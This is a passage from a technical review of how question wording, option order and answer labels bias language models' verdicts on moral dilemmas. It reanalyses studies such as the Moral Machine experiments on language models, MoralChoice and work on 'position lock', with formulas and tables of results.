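Huang and colleagues tested eight models in six languages on moral stories and found a lean towards "no" in all 48 combinations. Their average b, doubled to match the scale used for flip pairs, was −0.22. The size of the lean depended largely on the particular combination of model and language. On dilemmas, by contrast, they found that the pull towards "yes" or "no" differed between models in both direction and size.

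So moral content might add to the lean towards "no", but the comparison is rough. Many of the models in the logic test were small and performed badly. The nine that beat chance both when "yes" was correct and when "no" was correct had an average bias of about −0.13, which is not far from the result on moral stories, and seven of them leaned towards "no". Some of the logic questions also used ambiguous negatives such as "does it not follow". A proper test would put moral and non-moral questions to the same models in matching wordings, with "yes" and "no" reversed for both.

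The biases run in different directions, which is hard to reconcile with the general explanation that training makes chatbots cautious and caution makes them answer "no". The results fit better with each model having its own answering habits, which the wording, language and subject of a question can strengthen or reverse. Researchers therefore can't use a model's bias on contracts or headlines to work out how much to discount its "no" to a dilemma, and need to ask the dilemma itself both ways.

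## Why verdicts flip on close calls, and what reasoning changes

A model with a yes–no bias doesn't contradict itself equally often on every dilemma. If it strongly favours one course, it usually gives matching answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". If it barely favours either, the wording can decide the answer. Huang describes this pattern with a formula:

p+ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p− = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

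As before, p+ and p− are the rates of choosing the cost–benefit option when "yes" or "no" carries it. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's stance, from −1 to +1. Huang measures it without yes/no questions, by having the model rate how acceptable each course is and subtracting one average rating from the other.
- m, the push from the format, in the same units as the stance. A positive m favours "yes". The formula also works for position, with "printed first" in place of "yes".
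- s, how gradually the answer switches from one course to the other as the stance changes. It is unrelated to the token scores s(yes) and s(no) in the temperature formula.

For a model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the formula gives σ(2), or 88%, for one wording of an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) and σ(−2), or 12%, for the other. At θ = 0.6, it gives σ(8) and σ(4), both above 98%.

| Stance θ | Cost–benefit option when "yes" carries it | When "no" carries it | Bias b |
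|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | +0.76 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 27% | +0.68 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 73% | +0.26 |
| 0.6 | over 99.9% | 98% | +0.02 |

The push is the same in every row, but a researcher who tests this model only on easy cases, with stances around 0.6, will report almost no bias, while one who picks evenly balanced dilemmas will report a large bias. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a close call for one model may be easy for another.

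Sauter and Schirmer therefore report a model's "Boundary Mass", the share of scenarios in which its choices are near 50–50. If that share is high, frequent flips may only reflect the lack of a firm preference to begin with. A flip means more in a model with few close calls. The measure also distinguishes between two models that each choose an option half the time on average, one because its choices are near 50–50 in every scenario and the other because it consistently chooses the option in half the scenarios and consistently rejects it in the rest.

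Huang tested the formula by fitting it to answers Claude Haiku 4.5 gave without reasoning, then predicting the model's average bias on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes/no answers to them. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual one was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the actual one was −0.32, so reusing the old average of −0.33 would have been more accurate. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor. Nearly all the dilemmas in both sets were close calls for Haiku, so the test couldn't show whether the formula predicts how bias fades on easy cases.

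### Three meanings of a bias near zero

Several configurations had almost no average word or position effect across the 18 dilemmas in Huang's main results. The fitted values of m and s suggest three explanations.

GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had average word and position effects below 0.01. Huang counts 17 of the 18 dilemmas as close calls for this model, so a format effect had many chances to appear. The fitted m for the word effect was −0.03. Huang calls the model genuinely robust, but in the supplement describes the result more cautiously as a failure to detect an effect. The uncertainty interval for m runs from −0.12 to +0.09, and a true value of −0.12 would still give a bias of about −0.2 on an evenly balanced dilemma. The robustness is also limited to word and position, because the same configuration had a verdict-role effect of +0.22, a pull towards affirming that remains after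 word, label and position are balanced.

Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, because it clearly favoured the cost–benefit option on most of the other dilemmas. Its average word effect was −0.06, but the fitted values imply about −0.53 on an evenly balanced dilemma, along with a smaller position effect in the opposite direction. Few dilemmas were balanced enough to reveal either effect, since s was only 0.05 and even a slight lean would hide them. The estimate is rough, because it depends on very few dilemmas and its uncertainty interval extends to zero.

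Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had a total bias of −0.04, but the data barely constrain its bias on an evenly balanced dilemma. Its answers switched so abruptly (s = 0.03) that the data are compatible with any value from −0.94 to +0.07.

The value of s is separate from the sampling temperature, though both control how sharply answers favour one side. Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1, and s still ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. The value of s depends on how far apart the token scores for the two answers move as the stance gets stronger. Temperature acts later, at the last step, when the model turns those scores into probabilities.

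Huang checked this on two models with downloadable weights, Nemotron and Qwen, by comparing their replies with their token probabilities. The temperatures estimated from the replies were 1.00 and 0.90, close to the actual setting, while s was about 0.3 for both models. When the models reasoned before answering, s fell by about half.

### What happened when models reasoned

Models often produced no reasoning when asked for it. At the "low" effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of Huang's calls, Claude Sonnet 5 in 99.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in 60.5%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. A study that reports only the requested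 setting may be comparing two conditions that hardly differ.

The table shows each model's bias without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting Huang tested for it. The total is the bias when the prompt lists "yes" first. It equals the word effect plus the position effect, apart from rounding.

| Model | Total bias | Word effect | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 |
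| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.22 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 |

With reasoning on, the largest effects shrank considerably. Sonnet 4.5's total moved 0.70 closer to zero on matching prompts. In Sonnet 4.6, the position effect nearly disappeared but the word effect stayed. Some of that change may not be due to reasoning, because Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others. In a separate comparison with reasoning off, a related order effect in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved between June and August, although the model's name hadn't changed. GPT-5.4-mini instead developed a bias towards "yes", which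 was stronger at low effort (+0.18) than at high.

Luna's total hardly moved, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09 for no, low and high reasoning effort, while its verdict-role effect fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22. The total alone would therefore suggest that reasoning had no effect. But Huang measured the verdict-role effect with the answers A and B, and Luna reasoned more often in that format. At high effort, it skipped reasoning on 62% of the yes/no questions and 21% of the A/B ones. The total may have stayed flat partly because Luna often didn't reason about the yes/no questions. The 0.42 also depends on how Huang reversed the question. Huang got that figure by replacing "approve" with "oppose". When Huang reworded the whole question, the effect dropped to 0.13, which was not clearly different from zero.

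A model's average bias can also shrink because it has fewer close calls, even if the format sways each one as much as before. With reasoning, Haiku's fitted m for the word effect fell by 59%, but s fell about as much. For an evenly balanced dilemma, the formula gives a bias of −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it, so the wording affected fewer dilemmas but affected those just as much. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have improved even on close calls, although its fitted values without reasoning are unreliable.

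More decisive answers therefore aren't necessarily more robust. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found the same in an experiment that rewarded a model for its own moral arguments. After training, the model was more direct, but it accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%). It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%).

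Reasoning can also change the stance itself. At high reasoning effort, the ratings of the three OpenAI models Huang tested shifted towards the cost–benefit option by 0.10 to 0.19 on average, while the Claude models showed no clear shift. In Madur's test of 100 moral scenarios, turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Because Madur chose those 21 for their disagreement, repeating the test without reasoning would probably also have shown somewhat more agreement.

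### No preference, a weak one or an overridden one

When a model's verdict flips with the wording, the model may have no preference between the options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) makes the best case for this. In one of its examples, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money and picked "A" whichever option had that label. When the sum was smaller, it chose the car in both orders. On this account, always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Similarly, in *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), a theoretical model of economic choice, presentation alone decides between equally good options. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) adds some indirect support from questions about time perception. Larger models depended less on option order and were less likely to decline to choose, which suggests that both habits may be responses to uncertainty.

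But an indifferent model could also choose at random, which would produce no bias. Huang classes all 18 dilemmas as close calls for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and 17 for GPT-5.4-mini, yet the models' word effects were −0.70 and +0.01. Close calls make it possible for a bias to appear, but something else must cause it.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also distinguishes two ways of having no preference. An indifferent person finds the options equally good, while a conflicted person has strong reasons on both sides and can't rank them. A small improvement to one option should decide the choice for an indifferent person but might not for a conflicted one. GPT-4o's response to the smaller sum looks like indifference, but a choice between killing someone and letting hostages die could easily involve conflict.

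Forced answers don't distinguish the two. *Internal Pluralism* simulated respondents who broke such deadlocks in ways its analysis didn't assume. The estimated weights of their values could be badly wrong, but the average loss from choosing by those weights was at most 2.6% of the typical range of utility. Such errors matter little for recommendations but much more for research into what a model values.

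A model can also flip when it has a weak but real preference. In the first table, the model with a stance of 0.1 chooses the cost–benefit option 95% of the time in one wording and 27% in the other. Its majority verdict flips, but its average of 61% correctly shows a slight lean toward that option. Huang's data fit this reading well. Averaged over the wordings, the results closely followed the models' separate ratings across dilemmas, with correlations of 0.88 for Haiku and 0.92 for Luna without reasoning. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that small changes in framing easily change verdicts on Reddit dilemmas near a judgment boundary.

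Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning is the best example of a model giving yes/no answers that conflict with its own clear preference. Its ratings were at least 0.49 away from zero on eight of the 18 dilemmas and reached −0.95 on one about Robin Hood. But its total bias averaged −0.91, so at most one dilemma could have had no bias, and the model must have contradicted itself on dilemmas where its ratings were clear. About a fifth of its replies contained no usable "yes" or "no", which makes the −0.91 less certain. The ratings could also have a format bias, but they varied little across 24 differently worded versions. When the model reasoned, the bias shrank to −0.22 and the average rating barely moved, as one would expect if the model already had the stance but its yes/no answers had not reflected it.

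## The self-driving car dilemmas: preferences produced by labels and unbalanced options

A model can favour a label such as "A" or "Case 1", so replacing "yes" and "no" with such labels doesn't make an answer format neutral. Counterbalancing the labels averages this bias out, but if one kind of option keeps appearing under the same label, the bias looks like a moral preference for that kind of option. This happened in a 2024 study of whom language models would spare in a car crash.

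### Fifty thousand crashes

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that gathered about 40 million decisions from people about whom a self-driving car should spare after its brakes fail. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave the same kind of choice to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2, all long out of date. In one scenario, the model had to choose between "Case 1", in which the car drives on and kills three elderly people who are crossing on a red light, and "Case 2", in which it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its three passengers.

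A program generated 50,000 scenarios, but GPT-4 answered only 10,000 of them because of the cost. Each was a choice between two groups that differed in size, species (humans or pets), age, gender, fitness or social status. The scenarios also varied in whether the car swerved, whether passengers were at risk and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Takemoto dropped replies that chose neither case, which were about 5% of replies from the two GPT models, 20% from Llama 2 and almost none from PaLM 2.

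To measure how much each attribute mattered, Takemoto used the average marginal component effect, or AMCE:

AMCE = average over x of [P(spared | a₁, x) − P(spared | a₀, x)]

Here a₁ and a₀ are two values of an attribute, such as "young" and "old", and x is everything else about the scenario. In a choice between a young group and an old one, the AMCE is the share of scenarios in which the young survive minus the share in which the old do. It runs from −1 to +1, like the stance z, and zero means age made no difference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, a 2026 paper that uses the human data, gives an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young, which means people spared them about 75% of the time.

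Like people, most of the models spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. GPT-4 showed both preferences more strongly than people do. All the models except Llama 2 slightly favoured less fit people over athletes, whereas humans favour the fit. Also unlike people, PaLM 2 leaned towards smaller groups and people of lower status, and Llama 2 favoured passengers over pedestrians. Takemoto concluded that the models' preferences broadly matched human ones but were often less moderate.

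### How a labelling habit becomes a value

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and got nearly the same results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always answered "(B)" or declined to choose, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. The preferences were still statistically strong, which was suspicious because a model that always gives the same letter shouldn't show a preference about who dies. Oh and Demberg checked the scenario generator and found that it had distributed the groups unevenly between the two cases.

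Among the 8,342 scenarios about group size, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group in 6,256 and the smaller group in 2,086. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor the larger group, sparing it 75% of the time, for an AMCE of +0.5. It would also appear to favor pets over humans, the old over the young, the fit over the less fit, men over women, and people of high status over people of low status, each about 75% of the time.

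Most models don't stick to one label so rigidly. Suppose a model pays no attention to the scenario and answers "Case 1" with probability c. If "Case 1" spares the larger group in a share q of the scenarios, the model's AMCE for group size is

(2c − 1)(2q − 1).

The result is zero when the scenarios are balanced (q = 0.5), no matter how strong the labelling habit is. In Takemoto's scenarios q is 0.75, so the habit can produce any value between −0.5 and +0.5.

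The problem was worse for two other attributes. In every scenario with passengers on one side and pedestrians on the other, the generator gave passengers the same label. It also always gave swerving one label and continuing straight the other. For these attributes, a model's habit of choosing one label could produce an AMCE anywhere from −1 to +1, and no analysis of the answers could separate a preference for the label from a preference for the value. Legal crossing was the only attribute split evenly between the two labels, so a constant habit of choosing one label can't explain GPT-4's reported preference for people who obey the signal.

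The website for the human experiment randomised which outcome appeared on the left, according to the notes to Takemoto's data, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023). Any habit of clicking on one side would therefore have largely averaged out in the human figures, whereas the corresponding habit in a model directly affected its results.

Comparing the uneven distribution with the reported preferences suggests which findings it could have produced:

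| Attribute | Spared more often by "Case 1" | PaLM 2's preference | Llama 2's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Larger group | Smaller group | Larger group |
| Species | Pets | Humans | About neutral |
| Social status | High | Low | High |
| Fitness | Fit | Less fit | Fit |
| Gender | Men | Women | Men |

A bias toward answering "Case 2" would produce all five of PaLM 2's preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) puts the model's AMCE for group size at −0.3. If its answers didn't depend on the scenario, it would have to choose "Case 2" 80% of the time to produce that value. Oh and Demberg didn't retest PaLM 2, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but it would fit the reasons PaLM 2 gave in the original study. When Takemoto asked it to explain its choices, its explanation was often that fewer people would die, even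 when the groups were the same size or it had just sacrificed the larger one.

Llama 2's preferences are consistent with a habit of answering "Case 1", but the habit seems too weak to explain them alone. In Oh and Demberg's repeat of the experiment, Llama 2 chose "Case 1" in 53% of usable answers. A bias of that size in every scenario would give an AMCE of only +0.03 for group size, while bin Ahmad and Takemoto report at least 0.2 for nearly all the Llama models. Either the bias was stronger in some kinds of scenario than in others, or Llama 2 also responded to what the scenarios described. With the new labels, its bias towards "(B)" was strong enough to outweigh any response to the scenarios' content.

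### Balanced scenarios, reworded prompts

Oh and Demberg rewrote the generator so that each group was equally likely to appear under either label, and tested eight models on the new scenarios. One version of OLMo, a small open model, answered "Case 2" 99% of the time. Its AMCEs were close to zero on many attributes, as they should be for a model that gives the same answer whatever the options are. It still showed a marked preference for passengers, which is hard to explain given how rarely it chose "Case 1".

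The larger models depended less on the label. Llama 3.1 70B chose "Case 1" in 46% of scenarios and "Case 2" in 53%, while GPT-4 chose "Case 1" in 33% and "Case 2" in 59%. These two models and GPT-3.5 had clearer preferences than the small models, but many of those preferences differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported.

This kind of balancing is now common. Wasson and colleagues describe presenting both orders as standard practice, and Huang, who cites Oh and Demberg, also balances the labels.

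Next, Oh and Demberg checked whether individual answers survived small changes to the prompt. They did this with four models whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how often each model's choice of whom to spare differed from its choice under the original "Case 1/Case 2" prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)/(B)" instead of "Case 1/Case 2" | 53.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
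| Labels swapped, so "Case 2" comes first | 65.0% | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels left in place | 51.7% | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |
| Double bars between the sections | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| Triple hash signs between the sections | 21.7% | 12.3% | 28.5% | 11.4% |
| Instruction phrased as a question | 69.0% | 8.8% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| "Better for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14.5% | 10.7% | 36.0% | 13.9% |

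If a model guessed at random, about 50% of its answers would change. We should also expect some changes from a model with real preferences, because Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6. The effect of the separators is a rough estimate of this background variation. It was about 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, so the switch to "(A)/(B)" added perhaps 9 percentage points.

The two swaps help to separate a label effect from a position effect. Swapping only the labels changes whom a model spares if it always picks "Case 1", but not if it always picks the first option. Swapping only the scenarios changes whom it spares in both cases. Mistral changed 10% of its answers after the label swap and 78% after the scenario swap, so it was mainly following position. Oh and Demberg attribute the pattern to a preference for a particular label, but such a preference would have changed most answers in both tests.

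### Which preferences remained

These overall rates mix easy choices, such as between a person and a dog, with likely close calls, such as between a man and a woman. Oh and Demberg therefore also selected, for each attribute, about 1,000 scenarios in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They compared the answers to each scenario under the original prompt, a changed prompt, and the changed prompt with "(A)/(B)" labels. If the three answers didn't all spare the same group, they counted the scenario as flipped. Random answers would flip 75% of scenarios.

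For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of flipped scenarios depended heavily on the attribute:

| Difference between the groups | Scenarios swapped | Double bars added | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 4.3% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| More or fewer lives | 16.2% | 9.6% | 73.0% |
| Social status | 38.7% | 36.6% | 76.8% |
| Age | 72.5% | 49.7% | 80.3% |
| Gender | 76.4% | 63.8% | 88.8% |
| Fitness | 78.2% | 47.0% | 80.2% |

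When the order of the scenarios was reversed, the model still made the same choice between humans and pets in about 96% of cases, and between more and fewer lives in about 84%. On age, gender and fitness, its answers were about as inconsistent as random choices. Reporting only the average of these results would hide two fairly stable preferences.

Swapping the labels disrupted even those two, probably in part because lists rarely start with "(B)". Oh and Demberg suggest that the models' training may not have included this format. They found signs of such confusion in an easier test, in which one case killed the pedestrians and the other spared them without harming anyone. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 97.7% of the time with "(A)" first, but only 79.2% with "(B)" first. Llama 3 8B fell from 96.9% to 48.3%, which is no better than guessing.

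The easier test also shows how much a model's size and the labels can matter when the right answer is obvious:

| Pedestrians spared at no cost | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1/Case 2" | 90.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| "(A)/(B)" | 53.0% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 97.7% |

Llama 2 could evidently understand the question, since it usually answered correctly when the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". When they were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", its bias towards "(B)" was strong enough to override that answer. Its replies under the "(A)/(B)" labels therefore can't be used as evidence of its values, even on questions where it has a clear preference.

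Oh and Demberg argue that because the larger models can follow the instructions and get clear cases right, their inconsistency on dilemmas must come from an inability to reason about competing values. That doesn't follow for every attribute. A model may be indifferent between men and women, so that the label or the order of the options determines its answer. A model that flips on gender but consistently chooses to save more lives could have a sensible moral view or poor moral reasoning, and one-word answers aren't enough to tell which.

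Their narrower criticism is much harder to dispute. Takemoto's results for age, gender, fitness and status came from scenarios in which a model's habit of favouring one answer label could look like a moral preference, and at least one fairly large model had no stable preference on most of these attributes.

### The 52-model study

A month after Oh and Demberg's critique appeared, bin Ahmad and Takemoto published results for 52 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. They reused the earlier results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and tested the other models with the same prompts and scenario-generation method. They don't describe balancing the groups or swapping the labels, and they don't cite the critique. If the generator still had the flaw, the formula above shows which of the new findings are in doubt.

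The preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets have the strongest support. Many models had AMCEs above 0.5 on both, and the GPT-4 versions exceeded 0.9. A labelling habit alone could produce no more than about 0.5 on either attribute. It also couldn't explain both preferences at once, because "Case 1" usually spared the larger group and the pets. A habit of choosing "Case 1" would therefore favour larger groups, while a habit of choosing "Case 2" would favour humans. A model that consistently saves both humans and larger groups must be responding to the scenarios, at least in part. Oh and Demberg's balanced test of Llama 3.1 70B supports this conclusion.

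Neither preference appeared in every model. Llama 3.1 8B had an AMCE of −0.3 for group size, and the two smaller Gemma 2 models had −0.4, so all three seemed to favour saving fewer people. A labelling habit can produce values of this size. The smallest Llama 3.2 models seemed to favour pets slightly over humans.

Findings about passengers and pedestrians are the least reliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from −0.7, a strong preference for passengers, to +0.7, a strong preference for pedestrians, between two versions. Its values may have changed, but if passengers still always had the same label, a model that ignored the scenarios would produce the same reversal by switching from choosing one label 85% of the time to choosing the other 85% of the time. Claude models also differed sharply on this preference, with some at −0.4 and others at +0.5. Only a balanced retest could show whether an update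 changed a model's view of pedestrians or its tendency to answer "Case 1".

The flaw also affects the claim that larger models have more human-like values. bin Ahmad and Takemoto treated each model's nine AMCEs as coordinates and measured their distance from the human values. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, and larger open models tended to be closer. Random answers would give AMCEs of zero, which is about 1.1 to 1.2 from the human values they report. The typical open model was therefore no closer to the human values than random answers would be, and some small ones were farther away, at 1.5 or more. A strong label bias could easily produce distances that large, since it can move the value for passengers versus pedestrians alone to near −1 or +1, while the human value is 0.1.

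Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 configurations, using the same prompts and scenario method as before. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance from human preferences by about 21%. Models with extended reasoning were also closer to human preferences, especially the small ones. Takemoto interprets these trends as improvements in moral judgement. Some of the improvement may instead come from a weaker tendency to choose options by their labels. That tendency was strongest in Llama 2, the smallest model for which Oh and Demberg reworded prompts. If this explanation is right, the gap between small and large models should narrow when every group appears equally often under each label.

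## How balancing the option order can hide a model that ignores the options

Counterbalancing the option order would have prevented the error in the self-driving car study, but it removes a bias toward one label only from the average, not from the individual answers. A model that always chooses the same label averages 50%, the same as a model that is evenly divided between the options.

### MoralChoice and its six question forms

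In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built MoralChoice, an early large survey of models' moral choices. It has 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They gave it to 28 models, all now long out of date.

Each scenario came in three wordings, which Shi and Scherrer (2024) print in full in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*. The first asks the model to choose A or B, the second tells it to repeat its chosen action exactly, and the third asks whether it would prefer one action over the other, yes or no. Each wording appears with the actions in both orders, making six question forms. Scherrer and colleagues sampled five or ten replies to each form and averaged the results into a single probability per action.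 In the yes/no wording, swapping the actions also swaps which action "yes" stands for, so the average cancels a bias towards either word.

They didn't rely on that average alone. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when a model always picks the same action and 1 when it picks each action half the time. They also measured consistency, which is 1 when all six forms give the same probabilities and lower the more they differ. The two are related:

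entropy of the average = average entropy within each form + (1 − consistency)

A model that always picks the first action has an entropy of 0 within every form and a consistency of 0, while an evenly divided model has 1 for both. Both models have an average of 50% with an entropy of 1, but they differ on the right-hand side of the equation. Shi and Scherrer mention the first case in a footnote as an example of high certainty with low consistency.

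Six small models looked unsure even about the obvious scenarios, for two different reasons. Three of them, from OpenAI, were certain within each question form but inconsistent across forms, because their answers depended on the wording and the order of the options. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain in every form. GPT-4, two Claude models and PaLM 2 were both certain and consistent on most ambiguous scenarios, and they made very similar choices.

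When a model gave no usable answer to a question form, Scherrer and colleagues entered 50% for that form. A model that answered none of the six forms would therefore look evenly divided and perfectly consistent on their measures, although they also report how often models refused.

### Two models at 50%

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, examined what goes wrong when a researcher keeps the average but omits the consistency check. They don't attribute this method to any one study, but describe it as a combination of practices in current use. The researcher summarises a model's answers with a concentration index:

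index = average over all dilemmas of |P − 0.5| × 2

P is the share of answers in which the model chooses a particular option, counting both option orders. The index is 1 if the model always makes the same choice on each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. A low index is supposed to show that a model has no firm values.

Suppose a dilemma offers options X and Y, and the researcher asks about it 20 times with X as "A" and 20 times with X as "B":

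| Model | Chooses X when X is "A" | Chooses X when X is "B" | P | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "B" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Evenly divided | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always chooses X | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 |

The index can't distinguish the first two models because, in the terms used for flip pairs, it measures the size of the stance z and ignores the bias b. If b is the rate of choosing X when X is "B" minus the rate when X is "A", then b is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

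Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times on a dilemma that set fairness against total benefit. Because the option order was balanced, its P was exactly 0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved and had a P of 0.93, or an index of 0.86.

Won and colleagues use the term "position lock" for the first pattern, in which the model returns the same letter regardless of which option it labels. The term does not specify whether the model favors the letter or its place in the list, since the two normally move together. Balancing the option order also does not remove a verdict-role effect, because moving an option does not change whether it affirms.

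The same masking occurs outside moral tests. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Across 27 runs, the order of the texts decided the choice on 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

### Nine models and 18 trade-offs

Won and colleagues tested nine models from five companies in July 2026. They wrote 18 mild dilemmas, mostly set at work, in which no rule settles the conflict between values such as consistency and mercy, or confidentiality and care. The dilemmas were in Korean, and each model answered each one 40 times with a single letter.

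They counted a dilemma as locked if the model's more frequent letter was the same in both orders. The last column of the table shows the highest index a model could have if its locked dilemmas all split exactly evenly:

| Model | Index | Locked dilemmas | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 | 0.50 |
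| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 of 18 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 of 18 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 of 18 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 of 18 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 | 1.00 |

The index and the share of locked dilemmas have a correlation of −0.986, but most of it follows from the definitions. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, so having more of them lowers the highest index a model can reach. How close each model comes to that ceiling is more informative. A model that was evenly divided on many dilemmas would fall far below its ceiling, and none of the nine models did.

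The average can therefore be misleading when a model has firm preferences on some dilemmas. Opus's index was 0.17 on the 11 dilemmas where it was locked and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet's was 0.09 on its locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the rest. The higher figures don't show how either model would choose on the locked dilemmas, because the models may have had weaker preferences there to begin with.

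Some locks also occur by chance. With 20 answers in each order, a model that flips a fair coin has a 41.2% chance of giving mostly "A", the same chance of giving mostly "B", and a 17.6% chance of a tie. The chance of the same majority in both orders is

2 × 0.412² = 0.339,

or about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 are far above that, and Opus's 11 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Sonnet's nine would occur about 12% of the time, so Won and colleagues leave its result undetermined.

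Their test may be too cautious about Sonnet, because it assumes a model with no preference on any of the 18 dilemmas. Sonnet's index of 0.87 on the nine unlocked dilemmas means that at most one of them could have been evenly split. If Sonnet had no preference on that one or on the nine locked dilemmas, three or four of those ten would be expected to lock by chance, and nine or more would lock less than once in a thousand times. Sonnet probably did have some bias towards a letter, but a count of majorities can't show how strong it was. Comparing the two rates on each dilemma, as b does, would use more of the data.

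Errors in reading the replies can also create a false lock. On one dilemma, Haiku often refused with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The program that read the answers picked a letter out of these sentences, which made the dilemma look locked. Won and colleagues found the error because they had kept the full replies, then counted only replies that began with "A" or "B".

### What loosened the lock

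The first answers from Opus and Sonnet came through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions to the user's question. DeepSeek's came through a general-purpose agent program that limited its reasoning. Won and colleagues then repeated the test through a direct connection to each model, and again with reasoning enabled:

| Model | Measure | Original program | Direct connection | Reasoning enabled |
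|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8 | Share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | Index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 5 | Share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek | Index | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | Share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

DeepSeek has no middle result because it returns an empty reply when it can't reason.

An auditor who used only the original programs would have reported that DeepSeek had almost no preferences and Opus had weak ones. Both results changed greatly with a different form of access, although the dilemmas and the models' names stayed the same. Won and colleagues argue only that the first results measured something other than values. They don't regard the results with reasoning as the models' true values.

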